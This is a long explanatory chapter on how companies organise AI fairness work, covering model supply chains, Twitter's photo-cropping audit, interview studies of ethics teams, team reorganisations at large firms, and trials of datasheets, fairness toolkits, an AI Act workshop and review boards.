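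Suppose the small networking site rents its ranking model. Across all the provider's customers, women scored 0.3 accept 30% of invitations, the same as men, but at this site they accept 34%. The provider doesn't notice the error because it checks only the overall figures. The site can correct the scores itself, much as LinkedIn did, without seeing inside the model, if it knows members' genders and whether they accepted. It adds 0.04 to these women's scores. The provider then improves the model without telling anyone, and the same women now score 0.34. The site's correction raises their scores to 0.38, which overrates them.

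A general-purpose language model is harder to correct, because it produces text instead of a score that the customer can adjust. Several companies may also give it hidden instructions, called system prompts. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can see only the prompts it added. For example, a provider might tell its model to show people of many backgrounds in pictures, and an application company might tell it to show a typical engineer. If the pictures look odd or biased, each company would have to explain them knowing only its own instruction.

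The provider also usually has more power than its customer. A large provider has many customers and can manage without any one of them, but a customer may have built its whole product around the model. Cobbe and colleagues describe take-it-or-leave-it contracts in which providers disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use their services, and keep the right to change or withdraw them. A small customer can ask for error rates by group, but it has little leverage if the provider refuses.

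Widder and Nafus would like customers to routinely ask such questions, as they do in supply chains for physical goods, and to back them with contractual obligations. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers what they plan to do with a model, as banks ask clients about their business. They admit that asking reveals only a step or two of the supply chain.

Better disclosure also can't reveal risks that suppliers don't know about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers may keep risks confidential or be unaware of them, and that some risks arise only when different companies' technologies interact. It proposes that the organisation using a system remain primarily responsible, while regulators also hold suppliers to account for what they contribute, know and control.

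The image tool would be a difficult case for such a rule. If the classifier came from an outside supplier, the supplier could truthfully say that it blocked exactly what it was designed to block. The safety analyst could still spot the problem, but the company's senior leaders could no longer solve it just by approving an exception. They would have to either persuade the supplier to offer a different setting or find another classifier.

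## Specialist ethics teams and their power over products

When no team is clearly responsible for unfairness, a company can set up a dedicated ethics team. Its members have the time, training and job titles that most people in the earlier cases lacked. But other teams usually own the products, so the ethics team has to hand its findings to a product manager who has a launch date to meet. At Twitter, the social network now called X, staff measured a disparity in one feature, and the company removed the feature.

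### Why Twitter stopped cropping photos

Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of each posted photo to show in its preview. In September 2020, users complained that when a photo contained a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, the preview tended to show the lighter-skinned one. Others said previews showed women's bodies instead of their heads.

The algorithm divided each photo into a grid and scored every point for saliency, meaning how likely people were to look there. It cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point unless the scores were almost symmetrical. It used where people look as a proxy for which part of a photo matters, much as credit scores were a proxy at CarCorp.

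*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how Twitter staff, including members of the company's machine-learning ethics team, tested its image-cropping algorithm. They used photos of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they placed a random photo from one group beside a random photo from the other 10,000 times, noting which photo contained the point the algorithm scored highest. Under demographic parity, each group's photo would contain that point about half the time.

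The algorithm strongly favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. When a white woman appeared beside a Black man, the highest score fell on the woman 63.5% of the time and on the man 36.5% of the time, a man-to-woman ratio of 0.57. The margin of error of about one percentage point covers only the random choice of pairs. The smallest group had 213 photos, so the result is less certain for the photos that ordinary people post.

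The racial gap also depended on how the researchers ran the test. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, the gap between white and Black men reversed and the gap between white and Black women shrank. The gender gap hardly changed. Many of the photos had dark backgrounds, so light skin may have stood out more when the algorithm processed two photos together. A Twitter user had earlier run 92 trials with faces on a white background, and the algorithm favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues call the contrast explanation speculative and add that it wouldn't excuse the disparity.

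Always choosing the highest score made small differences matter more. Suppose two people in a photo score 0.51 and 0.49. If 1,000 users post the photo, all 1,000 previews centre on the first person. If the algorithm instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, about 490 would centre on the second. But the same photo's preview would then vary between posts, which users might find confusing.

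The test didn't support the complaint about women's bodies. Among 100 photos of women and 100 of men, the algorithm cropped away from the head in at most three of each, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. Yee and colleagues still thought such a crop could do harm, because people who see a preview of a woman's body don't know that a number caused the crop.

This was part of Yee and colleagues' case for removing the cropping algorithm instead of adjusting it until the rates were equal. A preview that leaves out the Black person in a photo has a different meaning in a post about software engineers than in one about criminals, and the algorithm couldn't account for that context. Using it also meant assuming that every photo had an acceptable crop that a model could predict, when the person posting the photo might disagree. Letting users choose the focus would give them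 full control but add a step to posting. Showing the whole photo needed no model, but very long or wide photos would appear tiny. Yee and colleagues recommended showing the whole photo where possible.

Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the algorithm. It tested uncropped previews with a small group of users in March 2021 and launched them for everyone that May.

### What the ethics team changed

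The order of events makes it hard to say how much the ethics team influenced this decision. The researchers collected their photos in November 2020, a month after the company promised to rely less on the algorithm, so public complaints explain that promise better than the published test does. The team's analysis may have helped turn the promise into a decision to remove the algorithm, but this is an inference, because Yee and colleagues don't say who made the decision or whether anyone in product management objected.

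Product staff must have cooperated at some point for the new previews to be built and launched. Yee and colleagues recommend closer collaboration between machine-learning staff and designers, but they don't say how the two groups worked together on this feature. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can act on a fairness concern, but weak evidence about how to get a product team to agree.

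The concern was also fairly easy to act on, because users had already complained in public and the remedy was to remove something. At the invented lender, nobody outside the company knows about the disparity, and the lender can't simply stop deciding who gets a loan.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff in early November, including nearly all of the ethics team. Because the layoffs were so broad, they are little evidence of what the new management thought of the team's work on cropping. Uncropped previews could remain without the team because they didn't need continued testing, whereas regular tests for disparities stop when a company dismisses the people who run them.

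### Persuading teams that want to launch

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how ethics staff deal with product teams. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, along with four machine-learning staff who didn't specialise in ethics. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The Stanford policy brief on ethics work drew on the same study, so it isn't separate evidence.

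Most product teams were friendly to ethics staff and agreed that ethics mattered. They said they would like to help but had to launch first. Product managers controlled the time and money for extra work, such as relabelling a dataset, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to impress investors. Ethics staff often saw a product only after the model was finished, when a serious change would delay the launch. They had better experiences when they joined at the design stage.

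The ethics workers had no authority to order changes, so they had to persuade people. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" for this reason. One worked out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person attended the presentation of the results. Another rarely used the word "fairness" and instead offered to help the team build a better product.

Promising that fairness work will improve products is effective when the fairer product is also better by the company's usual standards, as it was for LinkedIn's list of recommended profiles. This argument would be less useful at the hypothetical lender, where the fairer model earns less, and an ethics specialist who had always relied on it would need another.

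Ethics teams seldom had the backing of senior leaders. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when it might delay a launch. A director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and a small team couldn't audit everything. His point about the workload was reasonable, but academics had repeatedly criticised his company, including the part where he worked, for racial bias in its algorithms.

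Some product managers may not know that their company has an AI ethics team. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their employer. Six acquaintances are too few to estimate how common this is, but the result suggests a problem that interviews with ethics staff would miss, since those staff mostly talk about the teams they have managed to reach.

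A specialist team can also give colleagues an excuse to do less. Some product teams treated fairness as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all of it to the ethics staff, who didn't know the model as well. Others listened politely and said they wouldn't act on the advice. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on such teams and worked with people who cared, so they may have spent the least time on the products that most needed it.

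### What the company measures

Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, that everybody is supposed to increase. Each team has its own targets that contribute to it, and managers use these targets to decide who gets promoted. An ethics specialist who asks a team to accept fewer clicks is therefore asking its members to make their own performance look worse.

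Companies could accept that cost if somebody proved that it prevented a larger one. One of Ali's interviewees had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that leaving the platform as it was would lose the company more money than slowing some activity down, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

The lender would have similar trouble. Its fairer model earns $485,000 on the 1,000 applicants instead of $495,000. If losing a discrimination case would cost $1 million, the switch pays for itself when it cuts the chance of losing by more than one percentage point. The $10,000 in lost profit is easy to look up, but nobody can show whether the chance fell from 3% to 1% or only to 2.9%. The calculation also leaves out the harm a wrongful refusal does to the borrower.

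In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) found similar problems when they interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. Unusually, the sample includes six people in product management, four in policy and three in law. All 26 did some work on responsible AI, but it was an official part of the job for only 15, and 14 worked on it alone. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later led Twitter's ethics team.

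Most interviewees said that no available metric captured the effect of their work. Those inside product teams often had to describe it in terms of clicks, new users or how many customers left. Some thought that a misleading metric was worse than none. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards, an argument managers can understand even if they don't care about fairness.

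Fear of publicity could also persuade them. Some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Rakova and colleagues found that in most organisations, people acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, especially from the media. This fits the events at Twitter, but it leaves ethics staff with little influence over harms unlikely to make the news.

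Some of Rakova's interviewees said their organisations rewarded complex technical work whether or not it was necessary. An engineer might therefore get more credit for an elaborate method of balancing crops between groups than for deleting the cropping algorithm, even though Yee and colleagues recommended deleting it.

Engineers often asked ethics staff for a target to meet. One of Ali's participants recalled them asking, "Is it 80%? 85%?" Ethics staff usually had no legal standard to give them, and some thought the question needed more discussion first. But a product manager may take a refusal to name a number as permission to launch. One ethics worker said it "would have just changed everything" if the chief executive had made a fairness measure one of the North Star metrics.

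### How company habits reshape the job

A company's habits can change what ethics staff try to do as well as how much they achieve. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They call most of them "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project is responsible for it across the organisation. Nearly all of them said outside criticism was a main reason their jobs existed, yet they had to respond to it using methods the company already liked.

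Metcalf and colleagues identify three beliefs behind those methods. The first is that technology companies hire the most able people, who can therefore be trusted to judge the ethics of their own products. This makes it easy to dismiss critics who don't know the technical details. The second is that most problems have technical solutions. This encourages people to look for the right toolkit or checklist, and to think that ethics "has been done" once they have used it. The third is that the market determines what is worth doing, so ethics staff tend to propose only measures that won't hurt profits.

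These habits are useful because engineers will use a tool that fits their normal work, and an ethics specialist who ignores the budget will be left out of most meetings. But staff may also stop raising questions that a tool can't answer. Yee and colleagues avoided this at Twitter by running the usual fairness test and then arguing that even a perfect result wouldn't justify keeping the algorithm.

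Metcalf and colleagues also worry that procedures can make problems seem normal. They cite research on the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after engineers and managers had followed their own risk procedures and gradually come to accept signs of danger. An executive at the lender might approve a model with an approval ratio of 0.79 because it is almost 0.80, then approve one at 0.77 because it is close to the last. Each decision looks reasonable, but after a few years the ratio could be down to 0.70 without anyone having chosen that limit.

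Companies also learn from each other, mostly by studying public failures. They rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so they learn little from each other's successes. This secrecy may also lead studies to underestimate ethics teams, because a team that quietly stopped a harmful product would leave almost no public record.

The three beliefs are the researchers' interpretation of what they heard and saw, and 17 interviews can't establish how much each one affects a company's decisions. But the interviewees' remarks support the point about money. One said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. Another said people would skip any process that added no value to their work, because nothing forced them to follow it.

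### Reorganisations and lost relationships

Ethics staff who depend on persuasion lose a lot when a company reorganises its teams. The intern in Ali's study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Several other participants complained about frequent reorganisations. Some of Rakova's interviewees said that whether they could resolve an ethical disagreement often depended on how many people in the organisation trusted them.

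Reorganisations disrupt product teams too, but a product manager's authority comes with the job, so a new one can set a launch date on the first day. Before they can influence a product, new ethics specialists have to find out who trained the model, who is willing to listen and who can get the data. Another reorganisation may begin just as they finish.

Companies have good reasons to reorganise, since products change and some teams stop being useful. They could limit the damage by recording past fairness findings and keeping the same specialist on a product when its managers change. Written records would have helped the intern, but they can't replace an engineer who used to answer questions.

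### Responsibility without a veto

Even a well-connected ethics specialist may be unable to stop a launch. A data scientist who had trouble getting ethical concerns from their managers to the responsible AI team told Rakova and colleagues that "more senior people are making the decisions." Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

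Specialists can still end up feeling responsible for the result. One of Ali's interviewees had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistle-blower without any protection. He said ethics staff often had to tell a team to abandon a product, although they weren't senior enough to make that decision.

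Speaking up could damage a career. As in the study of 17 companies, people from marginalised groups often had the most reason to speak up and risked the most by doing so. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020, after a dispute over a research paper, was widely reported.

A veto would make it part of somebody's job to block products they object to. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how a typical AI company could change. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to stop a system without being overruled, including employees with whistle-blower protection, internal committees, investors and board members. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, and the workshop didn't test the proposal in a company.

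An ethics team with an absolute veto has a reason to be too strict if it gets blamed for harmful launches but not for blocking useful products. If it stops the lender's model because of the gap in approvals, the lender may go back to loan officers who are less fair than the model. Product teams might also describe their work in ways that avoid a review. A more realistic rule would let the ethics team stop a launch unless a named executive overrules it in writing. The executive could still choose profit, but couldn't later say that nobody had raised the problem.

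A few of Ali's participants worked at companies where an early assessment sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked this arrangement. Most others had no formal process, and some said they were in a worse position than privacy and security staff.

### Where to put the team

A central ethics team that serves the whole company can apply the same standards to every product, notice when two teams have the same problem, and criticise a launch without threatening its own bonus. However, it is distant from the daily work on each product. Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, carried out over 500 reviews in 2023, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. At that rate, about two every working day, a small team can probably examine only a few projects in depth.

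Specialists embedded in a product team hear about a new model while it is still an idea, and they know which engineer to ask about the data. But they may have the same manager and targets as everybody else on the team, which can narrow their job. Rakova's interviewees in product teams, for example, had to explain their work in terms of clicks and new users.

In a mixed arrangement, specialists work with product teams but also belong to a central group. The group sets common standards, decides its members' pay and promotion, and takes serious disagreements to senior managers. Rakova and colleagues found some organisations moving in this direction, with responsible AI roles that worked across product teams or closely with lawyers and policy staff. They also cite research on corporate privacy work that recommends expertise inside business units, a specialist who connects them, and attention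 from the board.

The mixed arrangement seems best for a large company because it gives specialists early access without making the product manager their only boss. It costs more, and a specialist with two managers can get contradictory instructions. A startup with one product gains little from a central group and may do better with a single specialist who reports to the founder. None of these studies compared the arrangements by measuring whether products became fairer, so the arguments for each are based mostly on interviews and reasoning about incentives.

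Metcalf's interviewees disagreed about whether ethics staff should report to an executive who deals mainly with internal matters, such as the chief technology officer, or one who also deals with people outside the company, such as the chief legal counsel. A chief technology officer can more easily get ethics staff access to models. A chief legal counsel may take outside criticism more seriously, but might see it mainly as a risk to the company.

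### Cuts and transfers since 2023

In March 2023, journalists reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven, helped product staff apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, but had fewer people to explain what the principles meant for a particular product.

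Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. The move could have given them earlier access to those products, but it also put them under managers who wanted to launch the products.

In early 2024, Google began restructuring its Responsible Innovation team, part of its global affairs division, after the team lost its leader. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a spokesperson promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The same year, Google moved responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* explains that the teams were moved "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

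In August 2026, Google announced that in early September it would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's remit is much wider than fairness. It tests models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Its transfer is only indirect evidence about fairness work, but the same questions about access and independence apply.

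Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the same article, Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the AI risk assessment team, said that the team's work wouldn't change, that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support publication of its research.

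Staff on DeepMind's AI responsibility team told managers that moving into Google's global affairs team would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) relays this from a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some also feared the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

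The concern about independence is reasonable because a division that lobbies governments has a reason to prefer reassuring results. But DeepMind also has a conflict of interest, since it wants to release its models. The concern about access seems stronger. Google itself argued in 2024 that responsibility staff should be close to the people who build models, and Ali's interviewees often had trouble because they saw products too late.

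A wider reorganisation had already strained the team's working relationships. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that DeepMind was losing Demis Hassabis as chief executive without replacing him, and that three of its engineers described a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. King's promise of access may help, but engineers with new managers and deadlines also have to make time for the team's questions.

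## Trials of ways to improve fairness work

Companies often move their ethics teams around but rarely test whether a new arrangement makes products fairer. Researchers have tested smaller changes, such as giving engineers better data. In the most convincing tests, researchers choose at random who gets the change. The groups then differ in other ways only by chance, so a large difference in results probably comes from the change.

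### Better data, a reminder and some advice

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 400 programmers each built a model to predict people's maths skills from the kind of information found on a job application. Roughly 80% were on a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers, who had more work experience. The researchers randomly gave each programmer one of four combinations of data and help.

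| Training data | Help |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting a biased sample |

The data came from an international test of adults' skills. In their preregistered plan, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" with a realistic selection bias against women. Each programmer's model predicted the scores of 20,000 other people, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real scores. They also gave the models pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

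Biased data caused most of the bias. Representative data helped partly because the models learned from a better sample and partly because programmers who received it worked longer and responded more to incentives. This extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit. An engineer with poor data may reasonably decide that more work isn't worth it, so a company should check the data its collectors supply before it blames the modelling team. Apart from that fraction, the published summary mostly gives the directions of the effects, not their sizes, so a company can't use it to decide how much to pay for better data.

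The reminder made the models more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less scattered rather than less biased. Suppose a woman's real score is 270. Without a reminder, half the programmers' models predict 240 and half predict 280. With one, half predict 250 and half predict 270. The average squared error falls from 500 to 200, but the average prediction is still 260, 10 points too low.

The guide explained how to correct for people missing from the data. One common method gives underrepresented groups more weight. If women are half of the population but only 20% of the training data, each woman's record gets a weight of 2.5 and each man's gets 0.625. This works well only if the women in the data resemble the women who are missing.

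Programmers who understood the guide built less biased models, but most didn't understand it, and the models built with the guide were worse than those built with only the reminder. The result for programmers who understood the guide is also weaker evidence than the other results, because the researchers assigned the guide at random but couldn't control who would understand it. Those programmers might have built less biased models without it.

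Women, members of minorities and people who scored lower on a test of implicit gender bias didn't write measurably less biased code than other programmers. The result is weak evidence about Black and Latino programmers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or roughly 20 people across the four groups. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions still cancelled out more error than averaging two men's, because men's errors tended to resemble other men's. For example, if two models' errors each have a variance of 100, averaging their predictions cuts the variance to 50 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 80 when their correlation is 0.6.

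The experiment also gave programmers more incentive to work on fairness than many companies do. They earned grades or prizes for accuracy on a representative population, so correcting the bias could improve their reward. The data scientists at the invented lender, however, are rewarded for accuracy on past loans. If those loans include few people from group B, a model that works badly for the group can still score well.

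### What engineers notice in a dataset

When better data isn't available, a company can at least tell engineers what is wrong with the data they have. It can do this with a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected, who is in it and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

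The 23 participants included 12 people who worked in the field and eight students. Boyd asked them to plan a system that would detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour for a chain of jewellery shops. They received 171 photos, which Boyd had chosen so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions that gradually led to ethics.

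| When participants first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If datasheets made no difference, a gap in their favour at least as large as seven against four would appear about 15% of the time. The one person who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but didn't open it.

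The datasheet also stated that the photos came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. The experiment therefore partly tested whether engineers notice a problem when a document points it out. But people also noticed problems while reading technical passages, such as the one on how the photos had been selected. One participant skipped through several answers with remarks like "do I care?", then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photos and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

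Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news. This may have made both groups more alert than usual, which could have hidden some of the datasheet's effect.

Participants who noticed the problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photos to reflect the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the population of criminals. Two wanted whatever mix would make the system similarly accurate for everyone. Two considered darkening the skin in existing photos, but one dropped the idea because people's facial features differ too. These participants worked alone and never had to agree on a fix, but a product team would.

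The interviews suggest that asking engineers about ethics directly could help and would take even less effort. Once Boyd asked participants directly, all but one could name a problem. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because engineers could eventually answer "no" automatically if the question were on every form.

Boyd wrote the datasheet for the experiment, using information from the people who had assembled the original photos. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often had trouble providing what somebody new to the data would need to know. A datasheet made from answers like these might be much less useful to the next team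 than Boyd's.

### Why a test of individuals leaves out the handoff

Cowgill's programmers and Boyd's participants could decide what to do without persuading anybody. A company engineer who notices that a photo dataset is mostly white men has to convince someone to pay for more photos, and perhaps a lawyer to approve collecting them. Neither experiment can show whether a reminder or datasheet would still have an effect when other people have to agree. The effect could be smaller in a team if a manager ignores the warning, or larger if one person who notices the problem can alert everyone else.

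In the randomised study *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), participants acted as managers deciding whether to use AI for hiring and lending. Those who read arguments that bias in AI is inescapable became more likely to reject the AI in favour of human decisions, even when it would have reduced racial and gender disparities. Information about how the existing process performed made participants more likely to choose the AI.

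This affects how fairness staff should present their results. If the invented lender's data scientists report only that the model approves group B at 0.75 times group A's rate, an alarmed executive may go back to loan officers, whose ratio is only 0.65, so the report should include both figures. But these managers were making hypothetical decisions alone, with no launch date or bonus at stake.

Experiments on whole teams are harder because a company has far fewer teams than employees. Suppose a large company randomly chooses ten of 20 product teams to hold joint fairness evaluations, and six of those ten reduce a disparity before launch, compared with three of the other ten. The success rate is twice as high with the evaluations, but if they had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 18% of the time.

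A company could learn more than it usually does from a new fairness process by introducing it to teams in random order and measuring disparities in every team from the start. Companies rarely introduce a process everywhere at once, so the teams still waiting could serve as the comparison. If several companies did this and pooled their results, the sample might be large enough to be useful.

### Whether a toolkit is easy to use and whether it works

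Fairness toolkits are free software for measuring and reducing disparities. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it, and Microsoft researchers started a similar toolkit called Fairlearn. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try both. The practitioners had never used a fairness toolkit, but they had already built a model to predict which Portuguese pupils needed extra tutoring. The study had no comparison group doing the task without a toolkit, so it is better evidence of how people use toolkits than of what toolkits achieve.

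Seven participants had built models that predicted a number. Five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits and their example code supported this better. Suppose a school has one tutoring place and marks pupils out of 20, with 10 as a pass. A model that predicts only pass or fail would group a pupil likely to get 9 with one likely to get 3, so the school couldn't tell which of them needs the place more. CarCorp's cut-off at a credit score of 500 had a similar effect.

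Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through how the choice of fairness measure or sensitive characteristics would affect the pupils. If the invented lender's data scientists also copied an example, whoever wrote it would in effect have chosen between demographic parity and equalized odds for them.

The participants had about half an hour to explore both toolkits, so the time limit may explain some of the copying. But they said they would do much the same at work. In a survey for the same study, 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

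The toolkits also gave limited help with handoffs. Participants liked a Fairlearn dashboard that charted disparities, because they could show it to managers and other colleagues who don't write code, but Fairlearn's developers had already stopped working on the dashboard. In the survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness problem, although the toolkits were designed for individual developers. Deng and colleagues suggest linking a toolkit's instructions to specific laws, which might prompt an engineer to talk to the legal team before choosing a measure.

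Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners a modelling task and compared how they worked with and without toolkits. They found that toolkits could improve or worsen the work, depending largely on the practitioners and their organisations. A toolkit can introduce practitioners to unfamiliar fairness measures, but it can also lead them to stop after calculating one, even though a product can cause harm that its error rates don't capture.

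Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications for *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* and found that most had tested the tools' usability. Much less of this work examined effectiveness, meaning whether a tool changes how people develop AI and what they produce.

A toolkit could be very usable but ineffective. A lender's data scientists might learn it in ten minutes, enjoy using it and correctly calculate that their model wrongly refuses 19% of the good borrowers in one group. If the lender then launches the same model, the toolkit hasn't made lending any fairer. To measure effectiveness, a researcher would have to check after the launch how many good borrowers the lender was still refusing, ideally comparing similar lenders with and without the toolkit.

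Usability still matters, because a tool is no help if engineers soon abandon it. It is also much easier to study than effectiveness. A researcher can test usability with a few volunteers in an afternoon, but testing effectiveness requires a company that will share its launch decisions and error rates.

### Turning the AI Act into engineering tasks

A company did give researchers that kind of access for *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026). Simon Jarvers was the AI governance officer at a startup with about ten people in development and related jobs, which made training software for industry. The startup's products didn't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones did. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tested a way for the developers to turn the law into ordinary engineering work:

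1. **Preparation.** Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the Act and adapted them to the company with its chief technology officer.
2. **Presentation.** Jarvers explained the requirements to eight colleagues: three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner.
3. **Assessment.** Three small groups wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and suggested what else it could do.
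4. **Prioritisation.** Everyone agreed where to place each suggestion on a chart of impact against effort.
5. **Follow-up.** The researchers turned the suggestions into specific tasks, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer, and added the tasks to the software that developers used to organise their work.

The presentation, assessment and prioritisation took 90 minutes, the most time management would give. To get even that, Jarvers held the workshop during a two-day strategy meeting the company had already scheduled.

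The staff saw some requirements as matching what they already wanted to do, some as describing what they already did, and some as mere administration. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed one example of each for eight weeks.

| Requirement | What staff did | Time | How staff saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic records of events in the system | Installed software that traces what the AI does | About 32 hours | Useful for finding errors |
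| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Checked the chatbot and recorded that it already did this | About 2 hours | Already met |
| Document how the system works | Drew diagrams of its structure | About 8 hours | Of "negligible" value beyond compliance |

The process worked best for the record-keeping requirement. Developers already wanted software that would let them investigate errors without relying on customers' incomplete descriptions, and in the workshop they realised that it would also help them comply with the law. But the installation hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. The Act requires some high-risk systems to record which person checked a result, but the finished software recorded only which customer's account had been used. Recording individuals could conflict with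 privacy.

Staff judged requirements largely by who would benefit, giving high priority to work that helped users or themselves and low priority to work that mainly helped auditors. This is sensible for a small company, but it could be bad for fairness. The requirement closest to fairness was data governance, which for high-risk systems includes checking data for bias. Staff at the workshop rated it low in impact and high in effort. The startup used other companies' models and didn't train its own, so staff weren't sure what they had to do to meet the requirement.

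Fairness could do badly on this test elsewhere too, because the people who benefit may be neither users nor developers. If the lender wrongly refuses somebody from group B, that person never becomes a customer. No applicant or other outsider would be in the room to object when staff put fairness testing in the corner of the chart for expensive work with little effect. A company could partly correct this by deciding before the workshop that certain fairness checks are compulsory and letting staff choose only how to do them.

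The evidence that the workshop changed people's attitudes is fairly weak. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But participants filled in the survey immediately after the workshop and put their names on it, a colleague who ran governance was going to read it, and there was no comparison group. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. This is more believable because it isn't what the organiser would have hoped to hear.

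The tasks are better evidence, because the workshop led developers to install the software, check the chatbot and help draw the diagrams within eight weeks. But the company might have installed the tracing software anyway, since its developers already wanted it, and none of the three tasks tested whether a product treated groups of people differently. Results from one startup with unusually willing managers also can't show how the method would work at a company where legal and engineering staff barely know each other.

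### Algorithm review boards

Larger organisations sometimes give decisions about models to an algorithm review board, a committee that examines them before use. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 technical staff in companies, government, universities and non-profits for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They found well-developed reviews of models in finance and similar boards in healthcare. Hospitals and universities already have ethics committees for research on people, but Hadley and colleagues concluded that these committees weren't enough to govern algorithms.

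The boards seemed to work best when senior leaders supported them and when they fitted into their organisations' existing reviews. Conflicts over money were the greatest obstacle. Ethics staff gave much the same advice in other interviews, so these findings are plausible, but interviews can't establish that a board made a product fairer. Organisations with supportive leaders might have fixed their models even without a board.

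A board can require people from different teams to discuss a fairness problem, which a datasheet or toolkit can't do. The lender's data scientist could bring the table of results to a meeting where a lawyer, a product manager and somebody with authority over the launch have to discuss it, and they could decide whether a wrongful refusal rate of 19% is acceptable.

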